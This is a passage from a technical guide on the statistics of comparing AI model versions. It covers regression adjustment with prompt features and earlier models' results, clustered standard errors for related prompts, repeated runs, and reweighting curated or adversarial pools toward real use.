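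A feature with a large regression coefficient isn't necessarily useful. Suppose a certain kind of prompt lowers a version's success rate from 90% to 25%, which divides the odds of success by 27. If half the prompts are of this kind, the feature explains 43% of the variation in results. If only 2% are, it explains 8%, although the coefficient is the same.

For success-or-failure results, an evaluator can estimate R² by subtracting the average prediction among failures from the average prediction among successes. Hammerschmied and colleagues note that this difference is Tjur's coefficient of discrimination. For version A in the 400-prompt example, the average prediction is 75% among successes and 37.5% among failures, so the estimate is again 37.5%.

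### How well labels predict success

Subject is the easiest feature to collect, but it often explains little. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, Messing found that differences between questions in the same subject category contributed 72.2% of the variance in accuracy estimates, and differences between categories only 7.7%. Subject category therefore accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance between questions. If two versions have similar success rates within each category, adjusting for category would reduce the variance of their difference by at most about 10%. This agrees with Mandujano Reyes's MMLU-Pro results, where a subject effect alone barely improved precision.

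Human difficulty labels can be even less informative, as in the GPQA-Diamond analysis mentioned earlier. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. An evaluator should therefore check a difficulty label against older models' results before relying on it.

### Earlier models' results as features

Older models' results on the same prompts are usually better predictors. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested how well those results predicted the results of Microsoft's phi-4 on 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their correlations. The final column assumes an even split between two versions that are about equally good on every kind of prompt.

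| Feature | Correlation with phi-4's result | R² | Extra prompts needed without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of one small mathematics model | 0.31 | 10% | 11% |
| Result of one small general model | 0.33 | 11% | 12% |
| Share of earlier models that solved the question | 0.61 | 37% | 59% |

Averaging over many models removes much of the noise in any single model's result. A single model that is closer to the new version can also predict its results better than the small models in the table. Wang's typical correlation of about 0.5 between models of similar accuracy implies an R² of 25%. For most teams, the previous version's results on the same prompts are probably the best feature they already have.

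The gain in precision can shrink if other features already account for some of the same differences. Kawano and colleagues estimated phi-4's accuracy separately on 34 types of task, with about 27 sampled questions for each. Using the share of earlier models that solved each question lowered the typical error from 8.2 to 7.4 points, which cut the variance by about 19%. This is well below 37%, probably because estimating each task type separately had already removed the differences between types.

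The evaluator should enter an older result as a feature in the regression rather than use it directly as the prediction. The augmented estimator stays consistent whatever fixed predictions it uses, but poor ones make it noisier. Arbour and colleagues show that unscaled predictions reduce a version's variance only if its results rise by more than half a point, on average, for each one-point rise in the prediction. Predictions from the small models in the table do not meet this condition. When Kawano and colleagues used the mathematics model's results directly as predictions, the typical error rose from 8.2 to 10.6 points. When a regression scaled those predictions down to about a third of their size, the error was 8.0 points.

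### Estimating a score from fifty questions

Benchmark prediction relies much more heavily on earlier models. A new model answers a small part of a benchmark, and a method trained on earlier models' results estimates the new model's score on the whole benchmark. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, when a new model answers 50 questions. In the last column, the earlier models are the weaker half of all models and the new ones are the top 30%.

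| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression that predicts the full score from those 50 results | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Augmented estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression in the second row estimates how earlier models' results on the 50 questions relate to their full scores. It has no term to correct its errors on a new model, so it fails badly when that relationship changes. The augmented estimator includes this correction and predicts the new model's result on each question from the earlier models' results. Averaged over the benchmarks, it reduced the error by 30.4% for similar models and by 12.6% for stronger ones. With 200 questions, the reductions fell to 12.4% and 2.3%.

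Zhang and colleagues also found that doubling the number of random questions beat every method, even for similar models. So earlier results are worth using if a team already has them, but running many old models to get this feature could cost more than running the new version on additional prompts.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) improves on the regression approach by selecting the most informative questions and using a more flexible regression. With 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, this method predicted scores on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers more accurately than competing methods. It suits repeated checks during training, when the new model resembles the earlier ones. But its predictions are too high for very weak models and too low for very strong ones, and Bowyer and colleagues advise against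 using it for models well outside the earlier range. They confirm that an estimator with an error correction works best for more powerful models, so a team deciding whether a new version is better than any it has tested needs that correction.

### Asking an AI how hard a prompt is

If no older results exist, an evaluator can use a language model to estimate the chance that a version will solve each prompt. Arbour and colleagues explain that such a prediction counts as an ordinary feature if the language model had no access to the results or the assignment. The evaluator needs a prediction for every prompt in the pool, including those the version doesn't answer. A predictor trained on the experiment's own results requires cross-fitting.

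Arbour and colleagues tested this approach in experiments on people. The table shows how much each set of features reduced the variance of the estimated treatment effect.

| Experiment | AI prediction alone | Other features alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default option for organ donation | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Default option for green energy | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Marketing email | 1.1% | 2.9% | not reported |
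| New search ranking on an online platform | 1.3% | 15.5% | 16.4% |

In the search experiment, the user's number of conversions before the test helped about twelve times as much as the AI prediction. The closest equivalent for a prompt is an older model version's result on it, so if an evaluator has that result, an AI's difficulty rating will probably add little. In these experiments the AI predicted human behaviour, though, and a language model may be better or worse at predicting which prompts another model will solve.

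Predictions are much riskier as replacements for missing results than as a regression feature. In the organ donation experiment, the raw difference between the groups was 0.04. Using the AI's predictions as a regression feature left the estimate at 0.04, but filling in each person's unseen outcome with the AI's prediction, without correcting for the average prediction error, changed it to −0.28. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) offers another safe approach, which combines predictions from several AI models with a standard augmented estimator. In large samples, the combined estimator's variance is never higher than the standard estimator's.

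Medical trials also give reason to expect only modest gains in precision. Arbour and colleagues cite a comparison of adjustment methods across 50 trials, where adjustment reduced variance by a median of 5% for yes-or-no outcomes. A team can forecast its own gain by fitting the planned outcome model to an older version's results on a similar pool and computing R². If the two versions being compared resemble the old one, R² is roughly the share of the variance that standardisation will remove from their difference. Matching that precision with raw rates would take about 5% more prompts if R² is 5%, and twice as many if it is 50%.

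## What if prompts are related, or do not represent real use?

The standard errors so far assume that each prompt is a separate random draw from the population, but many pools contain groups of related prompts. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, multilingual benchmarks translate one problem into many languages, and safety tests often include several paraphrases of one question. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several answers wrong. Ten questions about the same passage therefore provide less information than ten questions about different passages.

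Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models by comparing the ordinary standard error with a clustered one, which allows for related questions. The last column of the table is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error divided by the ordinary one | Equivalent number of unrelated questions |
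|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (translated maths problems) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

If the clustered standard error is right, an ordinary 95% interval on DROP would contain the population rate about 48% of the time. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the ordinary interval is nearly wide enough.

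### Adding up the errors within each group

The remedy for a standardised rate uses the influence function D_i(A), which is prompt i's contribution to the error in version A's rate. The contributions of related prompts depend on one another, but the totals for separate groups don't. The evaluator therefore adds up the contributions within each group before computing the variance:

SE² = (1/n²) Σ_g {Σ_{i in g} D_i(A)}²

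Here g runs over the groups. Squaring a group's total gives the squares of its contributions, which make up the ordinary variance, plus the products of all pairs in the group. These products are positive on average if related prompts tend to succeed or fail together. If every group has m prompts and any two contributions in the same group have correlation r, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With groups of ten, a correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the variance.

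In the notation of the earlier code, with G groups, the calculation is:

```
for z in (A, B):
    D[z] = (1 if z answered the prompt, else 0) / share[z] * (Y - h[z])
           + h[z] - rate[z]
    S[z] = the sum of D[z] within each group

SE of rate[z]           = sqrt(G/(G-1) * sum(S[z]^2)) / n
SE of rate[B] - rate[A] = sqrt(G/(G-1) * sum((S[B] - S[A])^2)) / n
```

*Causal Inference in Randomized Trials with Partial Clustering* (Nugent, Kakande and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for trials in which some patients belong to groups and others don't. A prompt unrelated to any other counts as a group of one. The method needs no model of how strongly group members are related, and the R package ltmle applies it when the user supplies a group label. When Nugent and colleagues skipped the adding-up step in simulations, false positives rose and coverage fell.

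A mixed model with one random effect per group is less flexible because, as Mandujano Reyes points out, it assumes the same covariance between any two questions in any group. If some passages have nearly redundant questions and others have varied ones, the model's standard error can differ from the clustered one.

The standardised rate stays the same, because the regression errors sum to zero whether or not the prompts are related. But any procedure that splits or resamples the data has to keep each group of related prompts together. In cross-fitting, all questions about a passage belong in the same part. The leave-one-out formula becomes a jackknife that leaves out one group at a time, which *Saturation in G* (2026) describes as a standard recommendation for g-computation with groups. For a bootstrap, Schnitzer and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of breastfeeding on gastrointestinal infection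 in infants*, suggest resampling groups instead of individuals. Kaplan's tests of self-interest and of acceptance of human oversight each have 180 prompts, made up of six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, so Kaplan resamples the 30 questions.

When groups differ in size, the evaluator must also choose what to average. Suppose a version solves 80% of the questions on 100 passages with two questions each, and 50% on another 100 passages with ten questions each. Its success rate is 55% per question but 65% per passage. The formula above is for the rate per question. *A new approach to hierarchical data analysis* (2017) instead gives every group equal weight and divides the variance of the group-level contributions by the number of groups. Both rates are valid, but an evaluator who averages within passages first, just to avoid the clustering problem, may switch from the per-question rate to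 the per-passage rate without noticing.

### Splitting passages between the versions

The effect of grouping on a comparison depends on how the evaluator assigns the prompts. Suppose the 400 prompts in the running example are 100 passages with four questions each, and all questions about a passage are equally difficult. Half the passages of each difficulty contain a hidden trap that lowers each version's chance of success by 20 percentage points on easy questions and 60 on hard ones. The table gives the standard errors of the standardised rates.

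| | Unrelated prompts | Each question assigned separately | Whole passages assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of A | 0.0312 | 0.0450 | 0.0490 |
| Rate of B | 0.0308 | 0.0403 | 0.0447 |
| B minus A | 0.0403 | 0.0412 | 0.0566 |

If the evaluator assigns each question to a version separately, both versions usually answer questions about the same passage. A trap in that passage then lowers both success rates, and most of its effect cancels in the difference. If the evaluator assigns whole passages, each trap lowers only one version's rate. The 95% interval for B's ten-point lead runs from 1.9 to 18.1 points when questions are assigned separately, but from −1.1 to 21.1 when whole passages are. In an offline comparison, an evaluator should therefore divide each passage's questions between the versions.

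Prompts in live tests often can't be treated as independent. In the GitHub Copilot experiments, Microsoft's engineers assigned users rather than individual prompts to a version, which keeps each person's experience consistent but makes each user's prompts a related group. The prompts' contributions then have to be summed for each user, and adding prompts from the same users will improve precision less than adding users.

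In a crossed design, the evaluator applies Miller's clustered formula to the per-prompt differences d_i. The evaluator subtracts the average difference from each d_i, sums the results within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled and assigned the subjects, not on whether results are correlated. Standard errors need adjusting if the sample contains only some of the groups in the population, or if researchers assigned whole groups to a treatment. If neither is true, they advise against adjusting, even when it would change the standard error. This reasoning counts against grouping prompts as a precaution just because they share a feature such as topic or language.

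They illustrate this with a simulated population of 100 groups, in which a treatment helps half the groups and harms the other half. A random sample of 1% of the population includes members of every group. The clustered standard error is many times the ordinary one, but the ordinary interval has the right coverage. Likewise, a team that samples prompts at random from the traffic of all its 12 products and assigns them individually shouldn't cluster by product. It should cluster if it samples only three of the products and wants a result for all 12. For a claim about the pool rate, the passages are fixed, so clustering by passage is unnecessary if the evaluator assigned the questions individually and the runs are independent.

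### Few groups

With few groups, an interval based on 1.96 standard errors is too narrow. Nugent and colleagues instead take the multiplier from a t-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of independent groups minus two. The multiplier is then 2.05 with 30 groups, 2.31 with ten and 3.18 with five.

Even with this wider multiplier, the interval may be too narrow. The variance is estimated from only a few totals, and a regression with several features can fit those few groups too closely. Nugent and colleagues ran simulations with 30 or 50 treated groups and found coverage slightly below 95% when the outcome depended on the features in a complex way. Features shared by a whole passage, such as its topic, are especially risky. For these, the earlier limit of one feature for every twenty prompts should become one for every twenty passages.

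In their position paper, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova also simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions in related groups. In the smaller samples, neither the ordinary interval nor Miller's clustered one reached its intended coverage. A Bayesian model did, by giving each group its own success rate and estimating how much these rates vary around the overall rate. The simulated data came from the same model, so the comparison favours the Bayesian method. The method also gives an interval for a raw success rate and does not use prompt features. A team with five passages can use it for a rough answer, but would learn more by adding passages.

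### Repeated runs of one prompt

Ten answers to the same prompt are the most closely related group of all. Averaging them reduces the noise from the model's varying answers, but does nothing about which prompts ended up in the pool. With K answers to each of n prompts, the variance of a raw rate is

{Var(x) + E(σ²) / K} / n

where x is a prompt's own chance of success and σ² is the variance of a single answer to it. Only the second term shrinks as K grows. In an example of Miller's, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Two answers per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

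Suppose a team collects ten answers to each of 100 such prompts. It could compute three standard errors.

| Calculation | Standard error | Suitable target |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the variation between answers to the same prompt | 0.013 | Pool rate |
| Treat each prompt's average as one result | 0.032 | Population rate |
| Treat all 1,000 answers as separate prompts | 0.016 | Neither |

The last calculation makes the interval for the population rate half as wide as it should be, so the interval contains that rate only about 67% of the time. For a standardised rate, the evaluator can use each prompt's average as the outcome in the logistic regression. The errors still sum to zero, and every prompt still counts once.

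Published evaluations often report uncertainty intervals that count only the variation between runs. Messing's examples include MLE-bench, PaperBench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OpenAI's system cards, and he advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Messing's intervals overlap for all 16 pairs, though they also include variation from the choice of harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools.

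Miller advises against trying to remove noise with fewer runs by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. In the example above, a temperature of zero could turn every chance above 50% into certain success and every chance below it into certain failure. Var(x) would then rise from 1/12 to 1/4, which is as large as the total variance with one answer per prompt, and repeated runs could no longer reduce the total. The team would also be measuring the model at a setting its users may never encounter, and the success rate can change. If the chances are spread evenly between one third and 1, for example, it rises from 67% to 75%.

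### Pools that nobody sampled

Experts write most benchmark prompts, benchmark builders discard the easy or ambiguous ones, and red teams search for prompts that make a model fail. These prompts are therefore not a random sample from a larger list. The standardised rate still estimates the pool rate, but the meaning of the population variance is less clear.

One answer is to treat a curated pool as a sample from Miller's hypothetical population, which would be all the prompts that the same people might have written and kept under the same rules. The population variance then describes how much the result would change if they built another pool in the same way. This matters because a lead that would probably vanish in a second such pool is a poor reason to prefer a version. NIST lets evaluators choose the target but asks them to state it explicitly, and notes that they often want to treat their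 questions as representative of a larger set.

The more cautious view limits the claim to the pool rate. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) argues that benchmarks test a fixed set of tasks, which makes it hard to reason about performance on other tasks. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech. Its estimates can be precise, but they are incomplete, and no variance calculation will reveal the omission.

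For a curated pool, the pool rate is the safer main claim. The population interval is still worth reporting as a check on whether the result depends on a few particular prompts, provided the evaluator describes the population as "prompts like these" and not as real use.

Adversarial pools need more care, because the selection can favour one version. Suppose versions A and B each fail 20% of users' prompts, each fails the same prompts on every run, and half of each version's failures are shared with the other. A red team collects prompts that A fails. On this pool A solves nothing and B solves 50%, although both solve 80% of users' prompts. Running A again or widening the interval won't correct this bias. The pool rate correctly describes how the versions do on A's known failures, which is useful for checking whether B fixes them, but it is not evidence that B is better overall. To compare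 the versions fairly on hard prompts, the team would have to search equally for failures of both, or choose the prompts without using either.

### Averaging over a different mix of prompts

Sometimes a team knows how its pool differs from real use. Half of the prompts in the running example are hard, but suppose the team's logs show that 80% of users' prompts are. The team can fit the outcome model to the pool and average its predictions over m logged prompts instead:

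μ̂_use(A) = (1/m) Σ h(X_j, A)

Here j runs over the logged prompts. The team needs the features of these prompts but doesn't have to run either version on them. In real use, A's true success rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.42, and B's is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.58. B's lead grows from 10 points to 16 because B is better only on hard prompts.

The choice of outcome model matters much more when estimating success rates for real use. The single logistic regression without an interaction gave exactly 60% and 70% in a very large pool, but it gives about 43.6% and 56.4% for real use. It estimates B's lead at 13 points instead of 16, and a larger pool won't correct this.

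The comparison is no longer protected against a wrong model, because the model's errors cancel only in the mix of prompts used to fit it. For A, the regression is 2.7 points too low on easy prompts and 2.7 too high on hard ones, so with 80% hard prompts its average prediction is 0.8 × 2.7 − 0.2 × 2.7, or 1.6 points too high. For B the signs are reversed, so the two errors add up in the difference between A and B.

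### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to add an interaction between version and difficulty, or to fit each version separately. The regression then reproduces all four success rates and gives 0.42 and 0.58. This works for any change in the mix of categories if the regression has a separate coefficient for each combination of version and category. It is less reliable for a numerical feature such as length. If the logged prompts are much longer than those in the pool, a small error in the estimated effect of length may make the average wrong too.

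Another option is to weight the results when fitting the regression. Each prompt gets the weight

w(X) = (share of prompts with features X in real use) / (their share in the pool)

In the example, easy prompts get a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and hard ones 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. As with the weights for uneven assignment, the errors then cancel over the intended mix, so even the model without an interaction gives 0.42 and 0.58 in a very large pool. When prompts have many features, the team can estimate the weights using a separate regression that predicts whether a prompt came from the logs or the pool.

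The augmented estimator uses the same weights to correct the predictions afterwards:

μ̂_use(A) = (1/m) Σ h(X_j, A) + (1/n_A) Σ w(X_i) {Y_i − h(X_i, A)}

The first sum runs over the logged prompts and the second over the pool prompts that A answered. For the wrong logistic model, the weighted errors average −1.6 points for A and +1.6 for B, which lowers A's estimate from 43.6% to 42% and raises B's from 56.4% to 58%. This estimator is doubly robust, so only one of the outcome model and the weights has to be right. *Extending inferences from a cluster randomized trial to a target population* (2022) derives an augmented estimator of this kind for trials with groups. If prompts are related, the evaluator includes the weights in each prompt's contribution before adding up the groups.

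All three repairs usually reduce precision when the mix changes substantially. Suppose each version answered 100 easy and 100 hard prompts, and the logs are large enough that the real mix is practically known. The standard error of the difference is then 5.5 points, compared with 4.0 for the pool's own mix, because the result depends mostly on the hard prompts. With smaller logs, the variance also includes Var{h(X, B) − h(X, A)} / m, computed over the logged prompts. This term replaces the pool's sampling term because the logs now supply the mix.

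Weighting the pool to match real use can make the estimate much noisier. If a kind of prompt makes up 40% of real use but 2% of the pool, each of its results gets a weight of 20, so a few lucky answers can shift the estimate. Weighting can't account for a kind of prompt that is missing from the pool. A regression would still produce predictions for it, but only by extrapolating from other prompts.

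### The assumption that remains

None of these repairs can remove the assumption that prompts with the same recorded features behave alike in the pool and in use:

E(Y^A | X, pool) = E(Y^A | X, use)

Suppose the pool's hard prompts are puzzles with a trick, while users' hard prompts are long but ordinary requests. If A solves 30% of the puzzles and 45% of the hard requests, its true success rate in use is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45, or 54%. Interactions, weighting and the augmented estimator all give 42%, because they apply the 30% rate to the hard requests. The estimate can also be too high, for instance if a version saw the pool's prompts during training. Adding features helps only if they distinguish the puzzles from the requests.

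Estimating the difference between the versions requires a weaker assumption than estimating each version's rate. B's estimated lead of 16 points is correct if, for each kind of prompt, B leads by as many points on real prompts as it does in the pool, even if both versions do better on real prompts. For example, if B solves 65% of users' hard requests and A solves 45%, the pool's rates for hard prompts are both too low, but its 20-point difference is right. The assumption is plausible for two similar versions, but less so if the developers tuned B on prompts like those in the pool.

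A team can check whether the pool's prompts behave like users' prompts only by using results on real prompts. It can run version A on 100 randomly chosen hard prompts from its logs and grade the answers. If A's true success rate on them were 30%, as in the pool, the standard error would be about 4.6 points, so a result of 45% would be strong evidence against the assumption. With a random sample of logged prompts of every kind, the team could also replace the pool's weighted error in the augmented estimator with the sample's average prediction error. The estimate for real use would then no longer depend on the assumption, although it would still describe only the period that the logs cover.
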